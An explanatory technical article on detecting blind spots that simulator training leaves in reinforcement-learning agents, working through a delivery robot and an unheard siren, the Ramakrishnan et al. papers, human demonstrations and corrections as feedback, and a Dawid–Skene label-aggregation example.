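# Blind spots that simulation leaves in autonomous agents, and how human demonstrations can expose them

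## How a gap in the simulator becomes a blind spot

Engineers train many robots and driverless cars in simulators, programs that imitate the world where the machines will work. Simulated practice is cheap and can run faster than real time, and a simulated crash hurts nobody. But every simulator leaves things out. A delivery robot might learn to cross streets in a virtual town that has cars, cyclists and traffic lights but no emergency vehicles, because nobody thought to add them. On a real street, it might then reach a crossing, see an empty road through its cameras, and roll out while a siren sounds around the corner. All its parts are working, and it takes the action that earned the most reward in the virtual town, just as it would if there were no siren.

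In research on autonomous agents, a blind spot is a situation in which the machine chooses a seriously wrong action because its representation of the world lacks something that matters. Ramya Ramakrishnan and Julie Shah at MIT, with Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft Research, formally stated the problem and proposed searching for blind spots before the machine goes to work by comparing its choices with those of a human who perceives what it cannot. They presented the idea in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* at a conference in Stockholm in July 2018. Besmira Nushi, also of Microsoft, joined them for a 2019 follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, in which the human has blind spots too. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a journal article by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues published in February 2020, extends the Stockholm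 paper.

In their running example, a driving simulator teaches a car to steer, turn and stop but contains no ambulances or fire trucks, so on a real road the car drives on when it should pull over. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, MIT's account of the research for general readers, says the car lacks the sensors to tell an ambulance from a large white car. The group ran its experiments in simple virtual worlds, not on an actual car, with a richer program standing in for the real world and a simulated human giving the feedback. The ambulance example therefore illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that the method works on a road.

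### States, observations and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent (any program that observes and acts) learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many tries shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. The agent's simulator policy is the one it has at the end of simulated training, before any contact with the real world.

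A state is the condition of the world at a given moment, including everything relevant to the task, such as where the robot is, what is coming down the road, and whether a siren is sounding. An observation is the world as the agent represents it. In the simulator the two are the same, because the programmers defined the state as a list of features and gave the agent that list. The real world contains features missing from the list. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore model the simulator as a Markov decision process, in which the agent has the full state at every step, and the real world as a partially observable one, in which the agent gets only an observation of the state.

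The agent keeps the same list of features when it moves from the simulator to the real world. Two real states that differ only in something outside that list produce the same observation, a problem roboticists call perceptual aliasing. This happens with the ambulance and the big white car. Since a policy is a function of the observation, it returns the same action for both vehicles. Driving on is right beside the white car but wrong beside the ambulance, so no policy that uses only this observation can be right in both cases.

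### Wrong physics, wrong appearance, missing content

The sim-to-real gap is any difference between the simulator and the real world that changes how well a policy works. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes how training carries such a gap into the agent, and mentions that simulated data often lack rare real-world events. It helps to separate three kinds of difference, because engineers have good tools for two of them.

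A simulator's physics can be wrong. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of causes, including joints that bend, friction that changes with speed, motors that respond late, and a battery whose voltage drops under load. A robot hand trained on simplified contact physics may let a real cup slip. A simulator can also get the appearance of things wrong. Real lenses distort images, and real depth sensors return gaps and noise that depend on the surface, so a policy trained on clean images may fail to recognise an object it saw thousands of times in the simulator.

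The simulator can also lack content entirely. The delivery robot made its mistake because its simulator had no ambulance, no siren and no rule about giving way to either. Work on simulated images for driving and drones uses the term "content gap", though usually in a milder sense. *CARLA2Real* (2024), which presents a tool for making images from the CARLA driving simulator more lifelike, attributes to NVIDIA a distinction between the appearance gap and a content gap in the position, frequency, scale and geometry of objects. *Scalable Modular Synthetic Data Generation for Advancing Aerial Autonomy* (2022) reports that researchers have done less about the content gap than about the appearance gap, and calls it the harder of the two. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020), which aims to reduce both gaps, assumes that the real and synthetic worlds share the same categories of objects.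 Such a method can correct a simulator that has too few trucks but not one that has no ambulances, because the list of shared categories is then incomplete.

*Physical AI* (2026), a book on robots and other machines that learn to act in the physical world, divides the gaps more finely. It separates gaps in dynamics and in observation from two that it calls "easier to miss": a distribution gap, where training does not cover the objects and situations that the robot meets, and an objective gap, where the simulator counts a real-world failure as a success. The siren falls under both, because training never covered it and the virtual town would have given the full reward for a crossing that blocks an ambulance. The book recommends looking for distribution gaps by breaking down test results by condition, which works only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

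Missing content escapes notice partly because of how engineers measure the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as the average discrepancy between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what does happen, taken over the states and actions that occur in the real world. A rare event has little effect on this average. More fundamentally, the comparison requires putting each real state into the simulator. A simulator without ambulances can't represent a street with an ambulance on it, so it makes no prediction about the ambulance that could be compared with what happened.

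Calibration has the same limit. Engineers usually correct wrong physics by adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches real measurements, but no setting can fix a model that omits a mechanism altogether. *Physical AI* gives the examples of a twisting cable and a compliant gripper pad. Varying the parameters at random during training also covers only what the simulator can represent. The book illustrates the problem with an imagined, benign case. Robots that open drawers in office kitchens keep stalling at one site. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the drawer opens easily, then take measurements and find that the real drawer has a soft-close damper that the virtual one lacks. This omission was easy to notice because the robot stalled repeatedly and the stalls were logged. A robot that crosses in front of sirens may log a hundred successful crossings before one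 causes harm.

Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for successful transfer begins with designing a simulation that represents all the variables relevant to the application. The later steps assume that someone knew which variables were relevant. Engineers now know that ambulances are relevant to driving, and adding them to a simulator is routine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that an expert could complete the representation if the true one were known in advance, but they are concerned with what is still missing after the engineers have finished.

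### Unable to sense, or trained to ignore

In the 2018 and 2020 papers, the agent lacks the feature that would distinguish an ambulance from a white car, so its policy receives the same input for both. In the 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead assume that the agent can perceive a large number of features but has learned to ignore many of them, because they were absent from the simulator or made no difference there. Their agent has features that would register an ambulance, but its simulator policy doesn't use them. In that paper, a "missing feature" is one like this, which is present in the data but missing from the policy.

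The siren can belong to either case, depending on the robot. If the robot has no microphone, its observation is the same whether or not there is a siren around the corner, as with the ambulance and the white car. If it has a microphone whose signal reaches the policy, but no siren ever sounded in the virtual town, the robot has a missing feature. A robot may also carry a microphone for talking to customers that isn't connected to the software that decides when to cross. Its crossing policy receives no sound, just as if the robot had no microphone, but its makers can fix this by changing the software instead of adding hardware.

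The possible repair depends on whether any of the agent's inputs distinguishes the two streets. If one does, someone can in principle find that signal and use it. Otherwise, the agent can at best mark the observation as dubious.

### Two formal definitions

The papers of 2018 and 2020 define a blind spot with the help of an oracle, the source of feedback in the experiments, which stands in for a human who sees the true state. Write s for a real state, O(s) for the agent's observation of it, and π for the simulator policy, so that π(o) is the action the agent takes when it observes o. The oracle supplies a function A(s, a), which equals 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. Then an observation o is a blind spot if

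there exists a real state s with O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

An agent has a blind spot when the action it takes is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. The 2018 paper defines blind spots in terms of simulator states and the 2020 article uses observations, but the meaning is the same.

The 2019 definition concerns real states directly. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that an agent can expect in the real world if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. A state s belongs to the agent's blind spots if

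Q(s, best action) − Q(s, agent's action) > ε,

that is, if the agent's choice costs more than a threshold ε compared with the best choice available. The threshold keeps small inefficiencies out. A robot that dawdles at an empty crossing loses a little, and nobody would want an alarm for it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add two conditions in words: the errors form clusters, and they result from features missing in the simulator, so a random slip does not count. They also point out that nobody knows Q for the real world, which means that the definition states what to look for and gives no way of computing it.

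The two definitions use similar tests but label different things. In the 2018 and 2020 experiments, the function A came from the same type of rule as the 2019 definition, under which an action is acceptable if its value is within some margin δ of the best action's value. If the two margins are equal, both definitions apply the same test to a single real state. However, the 2019 definition labels states, so at the crossing only the state in which the siren sounds is a blind spot. The 2018 and 2020 definition labels observations, so the whole observation "clear crossing" is a blind spot, including the visits when going is fine. An agent with no microphone can't use a narrower label because it can't tell when the siren is sounding.

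Taken literally, the "at least one" condition makes nearly every observation on a real street a blind spot, because almost any view of a road could hide a circumstance that makes driving on a mistake. The games in the experiments had a limited number of states, so the condition had a definite answer there. On a real street, it would need to be restricted to states that can reasonably be expected, but the definition includes no such restriction. In practice, the method softens the condition by training a classifier, the blind-spot map, that gives each observation a probability of being a blind spot. The agent also learns a cut-off from the oracle's feedback, and any observation with a probability above it counts as a blind spot.

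### Why more practice in the simulator does not help

It is natural to hope that a longer training run would take care of the problem. For the robot without a microphone the arithmetic points the other way. Suppose that a crossing is a single decision, that going earns +1 in the virtual town, and that the robot keeps an estimate q of what going is worth. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the observed reward at each try:

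q ← q + α (1 − q).

With α = 0.1 and a start at 0, the estimate reaches 0.65 after 10 crossings, 0.995 after 50 and 0.99997 after 100. It converges to the value of going in a world without sirens, so further practice makes the agent more certain of a number that is wrong for the street. This is why Ramakrishnan and colleagues distrust methods that have an agent slow down or ask for help when its own uncertainty is high. If the agent's representation is flawed, its uncertainty estimates are misleading, and the errors occur where it is most confident. Detectors of unusual inputs have a related weakness, since a robot with no microphone receives no unusual input at the crossing.

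Now give the robot its microphone. Let the feature f equal 1 when a siren sounds and 0 otherwise. In linear Q-learning, the variant with which Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained their policies, the estimated value of an action is a weighted sum of features. For going, it is

q = b + w f,

where b is a constant term and w is the weight on the siren. After each try the algorithm computes the error, the difference between the reward it should have predicted and the one it did, and changes every weight in proportion to the value of that weight's feature:

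w ← w + α × error × f.

In the virtual town, f is always 0, so the change in w is always α × error × 0 = 0, however large the error. If w starts at 0, it stays at 0 no matter how many times the robot crosses in simulation. On the real street, with the siren sounding, the robot computes q = 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 and goes. If going into the path of the ambulance is worth −100, w should have been −101.

In the 2019 paper's driving game, the agent has features that indicate the position of the closest ambulance in each lane, but it trains on a highway without ambulances. A feature that is 0 unless an ambulance is nearby therefore stays at 0 throughout training, and its weight never changes. If a feature is stuck at a nonzero value instead, its weight does change, but only in step with the constant term, so the agent still doesn't learn what a change in the feature would mean. In a neural network, training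 also changes the weights attached directly to an input in proportion to that input, so an input stuck at 0 leaves them at their starting values, which are usually random. When an ambulance later appears, it may change the network's output, but not in a way the network learned in training.

Memory can help an agent infer things hidden from view, but only if the simulator contains them. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy over beliefs, which are probability distributions over states that the agent updates from everything it has seen and done so far. In a simulator that contained sirens, a robot with a memory might learn to infer a siren it cannot hear by noticing that cars have pulled over and people have stopped at the kerb. Without sirens in the simulator, none of the states in the agent's beliefs includes one. The rule for updating beliefs multiplies the old probability by the likelihood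 of the new evidence, so a state that starts at probability 0 stays there, whatever the cars do.

### What the crossing is worth

What the robot should do instead depends on how often a siren sounds and how much each outcome is worth. Suppose a siren sounds on 1% of the robot's visits to a crossing that looks clear. The robot scores +1 for going when there is no siren, −100 for going when there is one, and 0 for waiting. It can also ask a human, who hears the siren and always gives the right answer, but each question subtracts 0.05 from its score.

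A robot that always goes earns on average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 per visit. One that always waits earns 0. One that asks each time earns 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, because the human sends it across on 99 visits out of 100 and holds it back on the other. A robot that can detect the siren and has learned what it means earns 0.99. The table repeats the calculation for rarer sirens.

| What the robot does | Siren on 1% of visits | Siren on 0.5% | Siren on 0.01% |
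|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes | −0.01 | 0.495 | 0.9899 |
| Always waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a human each time | 0.94 | 0.945 | 0.9499 |
| Detects the siren itself | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.9999 |

If engineers retrain a robot without a microphone on the real street, its policy must still choose one action for every visit to the crossing, because the crossing always looks the same to it. If a siren is sounding on 1% of visits, going earns slightly less than zero on average, so the robot learns to wait and never crosses again. At 0.5%, going earns 0.495 on average, so the robot learns to go and still rolls out in front of every siren. The switch comes at one visit in 101, and retraining doesn't teach the robot to cross only when it should at rates above or below that. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore argue against updating the policy when the representation is insufficient, and in favour of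 flagging the observation so that the agent can ask for help there. At 1%, flagging earns 0.94, compared with 0.99 for perfect hearing, and the difference of 0.05 is the penalty for asking.

In the last column, where a siren occurs once in 10,000 visits, going has a higher average reward than asking. Asking is better only when sirens occur more often than once in 2,000 visits. The clear crossing is still a blind spot in all three columns under the definition in the 2018 and 2020 papers, because one bad state is enough. Whether to act on the flag is a separate decision that depends on numbers a person has to supply. If the harm of blocking an ambulance is set at −10,000 instead of −100, the average reward for always going drops to about zero at the lowest siren frequency, and asking becomes better by a wide margin.

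The example favours the method by assuming that the flag is already in the right place. A robot that asked at every step would lose 0.05 each time, nearly always for nothing, and would need a human constantly available. The flag is useful to the extent that it is selective, and it can only be selective if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made this an explicit assumption in their 2018 paper. An agent with no feature for emergency vehicles, for example, may still observe a vehicle's size or colour, which correlate with being an ambulance. For the delivery robot, the observable clue might be that a crossing is near a hospital. If sirens are equally likely at all crossings that look clear, the robot must ask at all of them or at none.

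If the robot has a working microphone, the case for flagging is weaker, because retraining could in principle teach it what a siren means. But it would have to hear sirens first, and learning about them through accidents is harmful. With the numbers above and α = 0.1, a single crossing into a siren gives a reward of −100 and an error of −101, which lowers both the siren's weight and the constant term by 10.1. The estimated value of going at a silent crossing falls from 1 to −9.1, so the robot now waits there as well. Learning from human demonstrations avoids the accident. Even so, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) had the agent pass control to the human in its blind spots and left its policy unchanged. They reasoned that learning the correct policy can take far more data than learning where the present one fails, and that an agent missing some features may be able to recognise a dangerous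 region but not represent the right behaviour inside it.

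## What an agent can learn from watching or being corrected

To flag the right observations, the robot needs evidence from somebody who hears the siren. Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect this evidence in two ways. In a demonstration, the human does the task while the agent works out what it would have done at each step. In a correction, the agent does the task while the human watches and stops it when its action is unacceptable.

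### One crossing, watched and corrected

Suppose the delivery robot stands at the kerb, the road looks clear, and a siren is sounding around the corner. The real state s includes the siren, but the robot's observation O(s) is "clear crossing", so its simulator policy returns "go".

During a correction run, the robot starts to roll. A supervisor who hears the siren stops it and tells it to wait, so A(s, go) = 1 and the robot stores the pair ("clear crossing", 1). It stores nothing about the siren, which it cannot represent.

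During a demonstration run, the supervisor steers the robot by remote control and holds it at the kerb. Temming's *A new AI training program helps robots own their ignorance* describes the same situation, in which a human hesitates to enter a crosswalk despite having the right of way. The robot's software computes "go" but doesn't carry it out. It compares this with the human's "wait", finds an action mismatch and stores the same pair as before.

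When there is no siren, the supervisor of a correction run does nothing, and the robot records "acceptable", or 0. A demonstrator crosses, which matches the robot's action, so the label is again 0. The two methods give different labels when the demonstrator does something else for no important reason, such as lingering at an empty crossing to read a street sign. Crossing would also have been acceptable, but the robot records a mismatch.

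| Visit to the crossing | Demonstrator's action | Label from a demonstration | Label from a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren around the corner | Waits | 1 | 1 |
| No siren | Goes | 0 | 0 |
| No siren, demonstrator reads a sign | Waits | 1 | 0 |

After three visits, the robot's list of labels for "clear crossing" is [1, 0, 1] if it watched and [1, 0, 0] if the supervisor corrected it. The rest of the method uses one such list for each observation.

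### Five types of feedback

The 2018 and 2020 papers compare five ways of filling the lists. These include corrections, plain demonstrations, and demonstrations followed by a review, in which the oracle judges whether the agent's planned action would have been acceptable at each mismatch. In the example, the review would change the sign-reading visit's label from 1 to 0.

The other two types are baselines in which a program picks real-world states at random, and the oracle either judges the agent's action in each state or shows its own. Nobody can place a robot in random street situations, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that these conditions are unrealistic because a person would not give feedback at randomly chosen states. They use the baselines to measure how much the choice of states in the data matters.

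| Feedback type | What determines the states visited | Source of the label | Representation noise | Mismatch noise | Sampling bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The agent's policy, until the oracle intervenes | Oracle judges the agent's action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demonstrations by mismatch | The oracle's policy | Agent compares the two actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations with review | The oracle's policy | Oracle judges the mismatched actions afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |
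| Random states by mismatch | Chance | Agent compares the two actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random states with judgement | Chance | Oracle judges the agent's action | Yes | No | No |

Corrections and reviewed demonstrations differ only in how the agent reaches a state, so comparing them isolates the effect of the route. Comparing demonstrations with and without a review isolates the effect of harmless mismatches between the agent's actions and the human's.

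### What a label proves

All five types carry representation noise. The oracle judges a real state, but the agent has to record that judgement under an observation that other states may share. The labels for an observation can therefore contradict one another even if each is correct. Matheson gives the example of a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in what looks like the same situation, but wrongly the tenth time, when the other vehicle is an ambulance. A majority vote would label the situation safe, although the ambulance makes it a blind spot.

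If the feedback judges the agent's own action, a single "unacceptable" label proves that the observation is a blind spot, however many "acceptable" labels follow. An "acceptable" label proves only that the action was fine in one of the real states behind the observation. More such labels can make a blind spot less likely, but they cannot rule out another state that looks the same and in which the action would be a disaster. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a statistical method, the Dawid–Skene algorithm, to estimate how likely a blind spot is.

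Mismatch noise also makes the "unacceptable" label less reliable. A mismatch can mean that the agent was about to make a serious error, or only that there were two good ways to act. If the agent treated every mismatch as an error, it would flag many safe observations and keep asking for help it did not need.

Harmless mismatches are more common when the oracle tolerates more mistakes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the margin for acceptable actions by ranking all possible mistakes by severity and choosing a percentile as the cut-off. For the game Catcher, their lenient oracle used the 95th percentile and objected only to the most serious mistakes, so many mismatches were harmless. Their strict oracle accepted only the best action, so a mismatch was good evidence of an unacceptable action.

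Walking a robot down a street is probably closer to the lenient case, because there are many acceptable ways to do it. But mismatches are harder to define than in the games, where the agents chose among two or three separate actions and it was always clear whether two choices matched. A person steering a robot along a pavement will almost never pick exactly the speed and angle that its policy would have picked, so engineers would have to decide how big a difference counts as a mismatch. If the threshold is too high, they will miss a brief but meaningful hesitation at the kerb, and if it is too low, ordinary variation in steering will fill the lists with 1s.

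### States that nobody visits

Even perfectly accurate labels cover only the states that somebody visits. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The version that stands in for the real world also has bad fruit, which the agent can't tell from the good. A skilled demonstrator moves away from bad fruit, so the demonstrations show the paddle far from it, whereas the agent's own policy would move the paddle right underneath. Likewise, in Flappy Bird, the bird should stay low near copper pipes, and a demonstration shows it doing so, but the agent would have flown high.

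The delivery robot could face this problem across a whole route. An experienced courier might avoid the street next to the hospital because ambulances keep blocking it. The courier's demonstrations would then never include the crossing with the most sirens, but a robot that learned in simulation to take the shortest route would drive through it.

Corrections cover more of the relevant states than demonstrations do because the agent follows its own policy until it is corrected. In Catcher they produce data nearer to the bad fruit, and in Flappy Bird the oracle lets the bird fly slightly high before stepping in. But a good corrector always steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous states, so the agent gets no labels from them. When it later began a game of Catcher close to such a region, it did not move away because it had no information about that region.

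Reviewing the mismatches can make this bias more harmful. Suppose a demonstrator is far from a bad fruit and moving further away, while the agent would have moved towards it. At that distance, a lenient oracle accepts either direction. Without a review, the agent treats the mismatch as a sign of a blind spot and asks for help whenever it is in that position. The oracle then sends it away from the fruit, so the false alarm keeps it safe. A review changes the label to "acceptable", which is more accurate, but the agent then moves towards the fruit without asking and reaches states that no demonstration covered.

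Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which helped in the games. When learning from corrections, the agent uses its data to estimate which observations tend to follow others, then copies each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the path it would have taken. After being stopped at the kerb, the delivery robot would also flag the middle of the road. Some copied labels will land on safe observations, which the group accepts in return for a more cautious agent. When the agent learns from demonstrations, they add a limited session in which the oracle monitors and corrects it, so that the data include some of the states its own policy leads to.

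### How long it takes to meet a siren

A rare danger can also be missing from the data by chance. If a siren sounds on a fraction p of visits to the crossing, and the visits are independent, the probability that n visits include no siren is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability of a siren on each visit is p = 1%, the probability that 100 visits include none is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, even though they include one on average. To bring the probability of missing it below 5%, the robot needs at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1 visits, which rounds up to 299. For small p, it needs roughly 3/p visits.

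| Siren sounds on | Chance of no siren in 100 visits | Visits for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of visits | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 598 |
| 0.05% | 0.95 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 29,956 |

The third row is the break-even rate from the earlier example, one siren in 2,000 visits. If sirens are rarer than that, going earns more than asking a human. To show with 95% confidence that they are, and that the robot can stop asking, engineers would need 5,990 visits in a row without a siren. At 50 visits a day, that takes four months. Testing for the rate in the last row takes about 20 months, with a human present throughout.

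These numbers assume independent visits, but labels from a continuous run are not independent. A robot that records ten labels a second collects 300 in half a minute at one kerb. If no siren sounds in that time, the 300 labels provide little more information than one visit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that feedback collected along a run violates the usual machine learning assumption that samples are independent.

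The calculation also holds only if the human notices every siren. If a demonstrator misses one in five at random, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.8% and the number of visits needed rises from 299 to 373. If the demonstrator is hard of hearing and never notices distant sirens, no number of visits is enough. The 2019 paper addresses this problem.

The number of visits needed also depends on how finely the robot distinguishes places. If all clear crossings give the same observation, visits to any of them add to one total. If the robot can tell 20 crossings apart, each has a separate total, and 299 visits to each makes 5,980 in all. A classifier that generalises from one crossing to another reduces that number, but only if sirens depend on something the crossings have in common.

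### Staged encounters

Engineers can play a recorded siren at the crossing instead of waiting for an ambulance to come by. If the recording has a 50% chance of being played on each visit, the chance that five visits include no siren is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This is also much safer, because a robot that rolls out at the wrong time won't delay a real ambulance.

Staging a scene has limited value for finding new omissions, because people who think of playing a siren could also have put one in the simulator. It can still confirm that a known omission affects the robot's behaviour and show whether any of the robot's existing inputs change when a siren sounds. Letting other people choose the scenes would probably help to find omissions that the engineers have not thought of. A paramedic or a school crossing guard knows things about crossings that a software team may not.

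*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a user study of teaching aimed at particular gaps. Participants practised guiding a robot arm by hand, and the experimenters told them that the robot was learning to carry a mug of coffee across a table and was bad at it. Each task targeted a feature that the robot's objective left underspecified, such as people or a laptop. The experimenters also listed the four objectives for them, including keeping away from people and electronics. The teaching therefore addressed concerns that somebody had already identified, as it does when engineers stage a siren.

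Staging also distorts frequencies. By staging sirens on half of the visits, engineers can establish that "clear crossing" is a blind spot, but the resulting labels do not show how often the danger occurs in ordinary service. That rate matters for deciding whether to ask, and engineers would have to get it from another source, such as ambulance dispatch records.

### The effort of demonstrating

The oracle in the 2018 and 2020 experiments was a program that reacted at once and never got tired. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect real people to be harder to work with. Corrections take a lot of effort because somebody has to monitor the agent constantly, and slow human reflexes delay them. They argue that demonstrations should be easier to get because the human only has to act in the world.

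How easy it is to give demonstrations seems to depend mostly on the controls. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) measured the effort of one operator who guided a robot in virtual reality, with five seconds for each attempt. Of 230 attempts at a complete demonstration, only 10 met the criterion without touching a wall or an obstacle, and collecting those 10 took 35 minutes of a one-hour session. On the NASA Task Load Index, which rates the strain of a task on six scales, the operator averaged 60.8 for complete demonstrations and 46.7 for partial ones that stopped short of the goal. Robots retrained on either set did well. The effort measurements come from one person in one session, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

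The failure rate was much lower in the user study of *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), where participants failed at least five times on average for every ten successes. Many of them blamed the joystick. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the workload was generally low, perhaps because nobody was under time pressure. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares teaching by hand-guiding, joystick and gesture, argues that the teaching method strongly affects the demonstration.

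When a person struggles with bad controls, such as an awkward joystick, the robot watching them will record mismatches caused by the controls, which can be mistaken for blind spots. It is therefore better for people to demonstrate a job they already know with their usual controls, such as driving a car while its software computes what it would have done. Carmakers do something similar when they test new software on human-driven cars without letting it control them.

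### What an interruption means

A late correction labels the wrong states. Suppose the supervisor hears the siren a second after the robot leaves the kerb, and presses stop when the robot is in the middle of the road. The robot has already stored an "acceptable" label for "clear crossing", because nobody objected there. The "unacceptable" label goes to "middle of the road", where continuing to the other side may be the best action. Both labels are wrong, and the second breaks the rule that a single "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot.

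Such delays occur with real people. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise a car in a simple driving simulator. Sometimes the experts did not react in time. At other times they saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash. To correct for these delays, the researchers asked the experts to rate each intervention afterwards on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent.

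In the highway task, 34% of test drives ended early, for example in a crash, when training used the experts' ratings, compared with 58% when it used rougher ratings that the researchers had set in advance and 85% with a standard method that ignores delay. Zhu and colleagues also tried to account for the delay by having one of the rival methods treat all 30 steps before the human took over as bad, but it performed poorly. They suspect that these steps are a mixture of good and bad.

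An experiment with a simulated expert supervising a virtual humanoid measured the effect of delayed interventions more cleanly. With datasets of equal size, the policy earned a reward of 4,165 when delays were short, 3,714 when they were average and 3,343 when they were long. Both experiments aimed to teach an agent to act, so the results show that an agent learns less well from late interventions, but not how much the delay would degrade a map of its blind spots.

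*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when people intervene. Eight participants, all familiar with remote control, supervised simulated robot arms that were still learning three tasks, over about 200,000 recorded steps. People took over after a stretch in which the arm had stopped making progress or lost ground. The simulated oracle judges each action on its merits and steps in when the current one is especially bad, but the quality of the arm's current action was almost the same when people took over as at other moments.

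This means an interruption may be a response to any of the last several steps, and it is hard to tell which of them to label. Recent progress didn't reliably predict takeovers either. In a test by Teegavarapu and colleagues, 17.5% of the takeovers predicted from recent progress were real, compared with 11.4% for a model based on the current action and 8.4% for random guesses. People may also respond faster and more consistently to an obvious danger, such as a robot about to roll into the road, than to an arm fumbling with an object.

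The same study found that corrections were worse than demonstrations as examples of how to do the task. After a correcting action, the arm needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the human left the arm further from its goal than before. Poor corrections matter a great deal to an agent that copies its supervisor, but less to a blind-spot map, because its labels depend on when the human interrupts and not on how well the human then acts.

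People's opinion of the robot may also affect when they interrupt it, though sources differ on how. Zhu and colleagues designed their data collection on the assumption that experts come to trust a policy as it improves and let more errors pass. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their own earlier study, in which people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent. Unnecessary interventions add false "unacceptable" labels. Growing trust adds false "acceptable" labels, because the robot records silence as approval even when the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

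## Turning noisy labels into a map of blind spots

The robot now has a list of 0s and 1s for each observation it visited, and no labels for the rest. Many lists contain contradictions, and some labels are wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn these lists into a blind-spot map in four steps, which hardly changed between the 2018 and 2020 papers.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Group the labels | One label for each moment of feedback | One list of labels for each observation |
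| Estimate the true label | The lists | A verdict for each visited observation, "blind spot" or "safe", with a confidence |
| Train a classifier | The verdicts, the confidences and the features of each observation | A score for any observation, visited or not |
| Set the threshold | Scores on held-back data and the estimated share of blind spots | A cut-off above which the agent asks for help |

Grouping labels by observation is easy in the game Catcher, where each observation is just three numbers (the paddle's position and the fruit's two coordinates) and the same observations keep recurring. A delivery robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so nearly every list would hold a single label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest first clustering similar situations, but they did not test this. The clusters would have to be small enough not to mix labels from a hospital crossing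 with those from a back lane, but large enough to give each list a usable number of labels.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The second step uses a method from medical statistics. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. They needed the true answers to measure the error rates, and the error rates to work out the most likely answers. They used expectation maximisation (EM), which starts from a rough guess at the answers and alternates between the two calculations until the estimates stop changing.

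For blind spots, suppose that an observation has n labels, of which u are "unacceptable", and let L be the current probability that it is a blind spot. The algorithm starts with the plain average:

L = u / n.

The M-step then estimates three numbers from all N observations together. The prior α is the share of observations that are blind spots. The other two, b and c, are the probabilities that a label is "unacceptable" when it comes from a blind spot and from a safe observation respectively:

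α = Σ L / N

b = Σ L u / Σ L n

c = Σ (1 − L) u / Σ (1 − L) n.

Together with 1 − b and 1 − c, these rates make up the confusion matrix, a two-by-two table of how often each kind of observation produces each kind of label. The E-step uses them to calculate a new L for every observation by Bayes' rule:

L = B / (B + S), where B = α bᵘ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵘ and S = (1 − α) cᵘ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵘ.

B measures how well the list fits a blind spot, and S measures how well it fits a safe observation. The new values of L go back into the M-step, and the cycle repeats.

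### Four crossings with ten labels each

Suppose the robot watches ten demonstrations at each of four crossings that it can tell apart. Its planned action differs from the human's on none of the visits to a back lane, one visit to a school crossing, four to a market crossing and six to a hospital crossing. The starting values of L are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first M-step gives

α = (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.275

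b = (0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6) / (10 × 1.1) = 5.3 / 11 ≈ 0.482

c = (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6) / (10 × 2.9) = 5.7 / 29 ≈ 0.197.

For the market crossing, unrounded values of b and c give a B of about 0.000287 and an S of about 0.000291, so L is 0.496, or nearly even odds. The table shows all four crossings over further passes.

| Crossing | "Unacceptable" labels out of 10 | Start | First pass | Second pass | Final value | Majority vote |
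|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back lane | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Safe |
| School | 1 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.035 | Safe |
| Market | 4 | 0.4 | 0.496 | 0.790 | 0.996 | Safe |
| Hospital | 6 | 0.6 | 0.934 | 0.995 | Over 0.999 | Blind spot |

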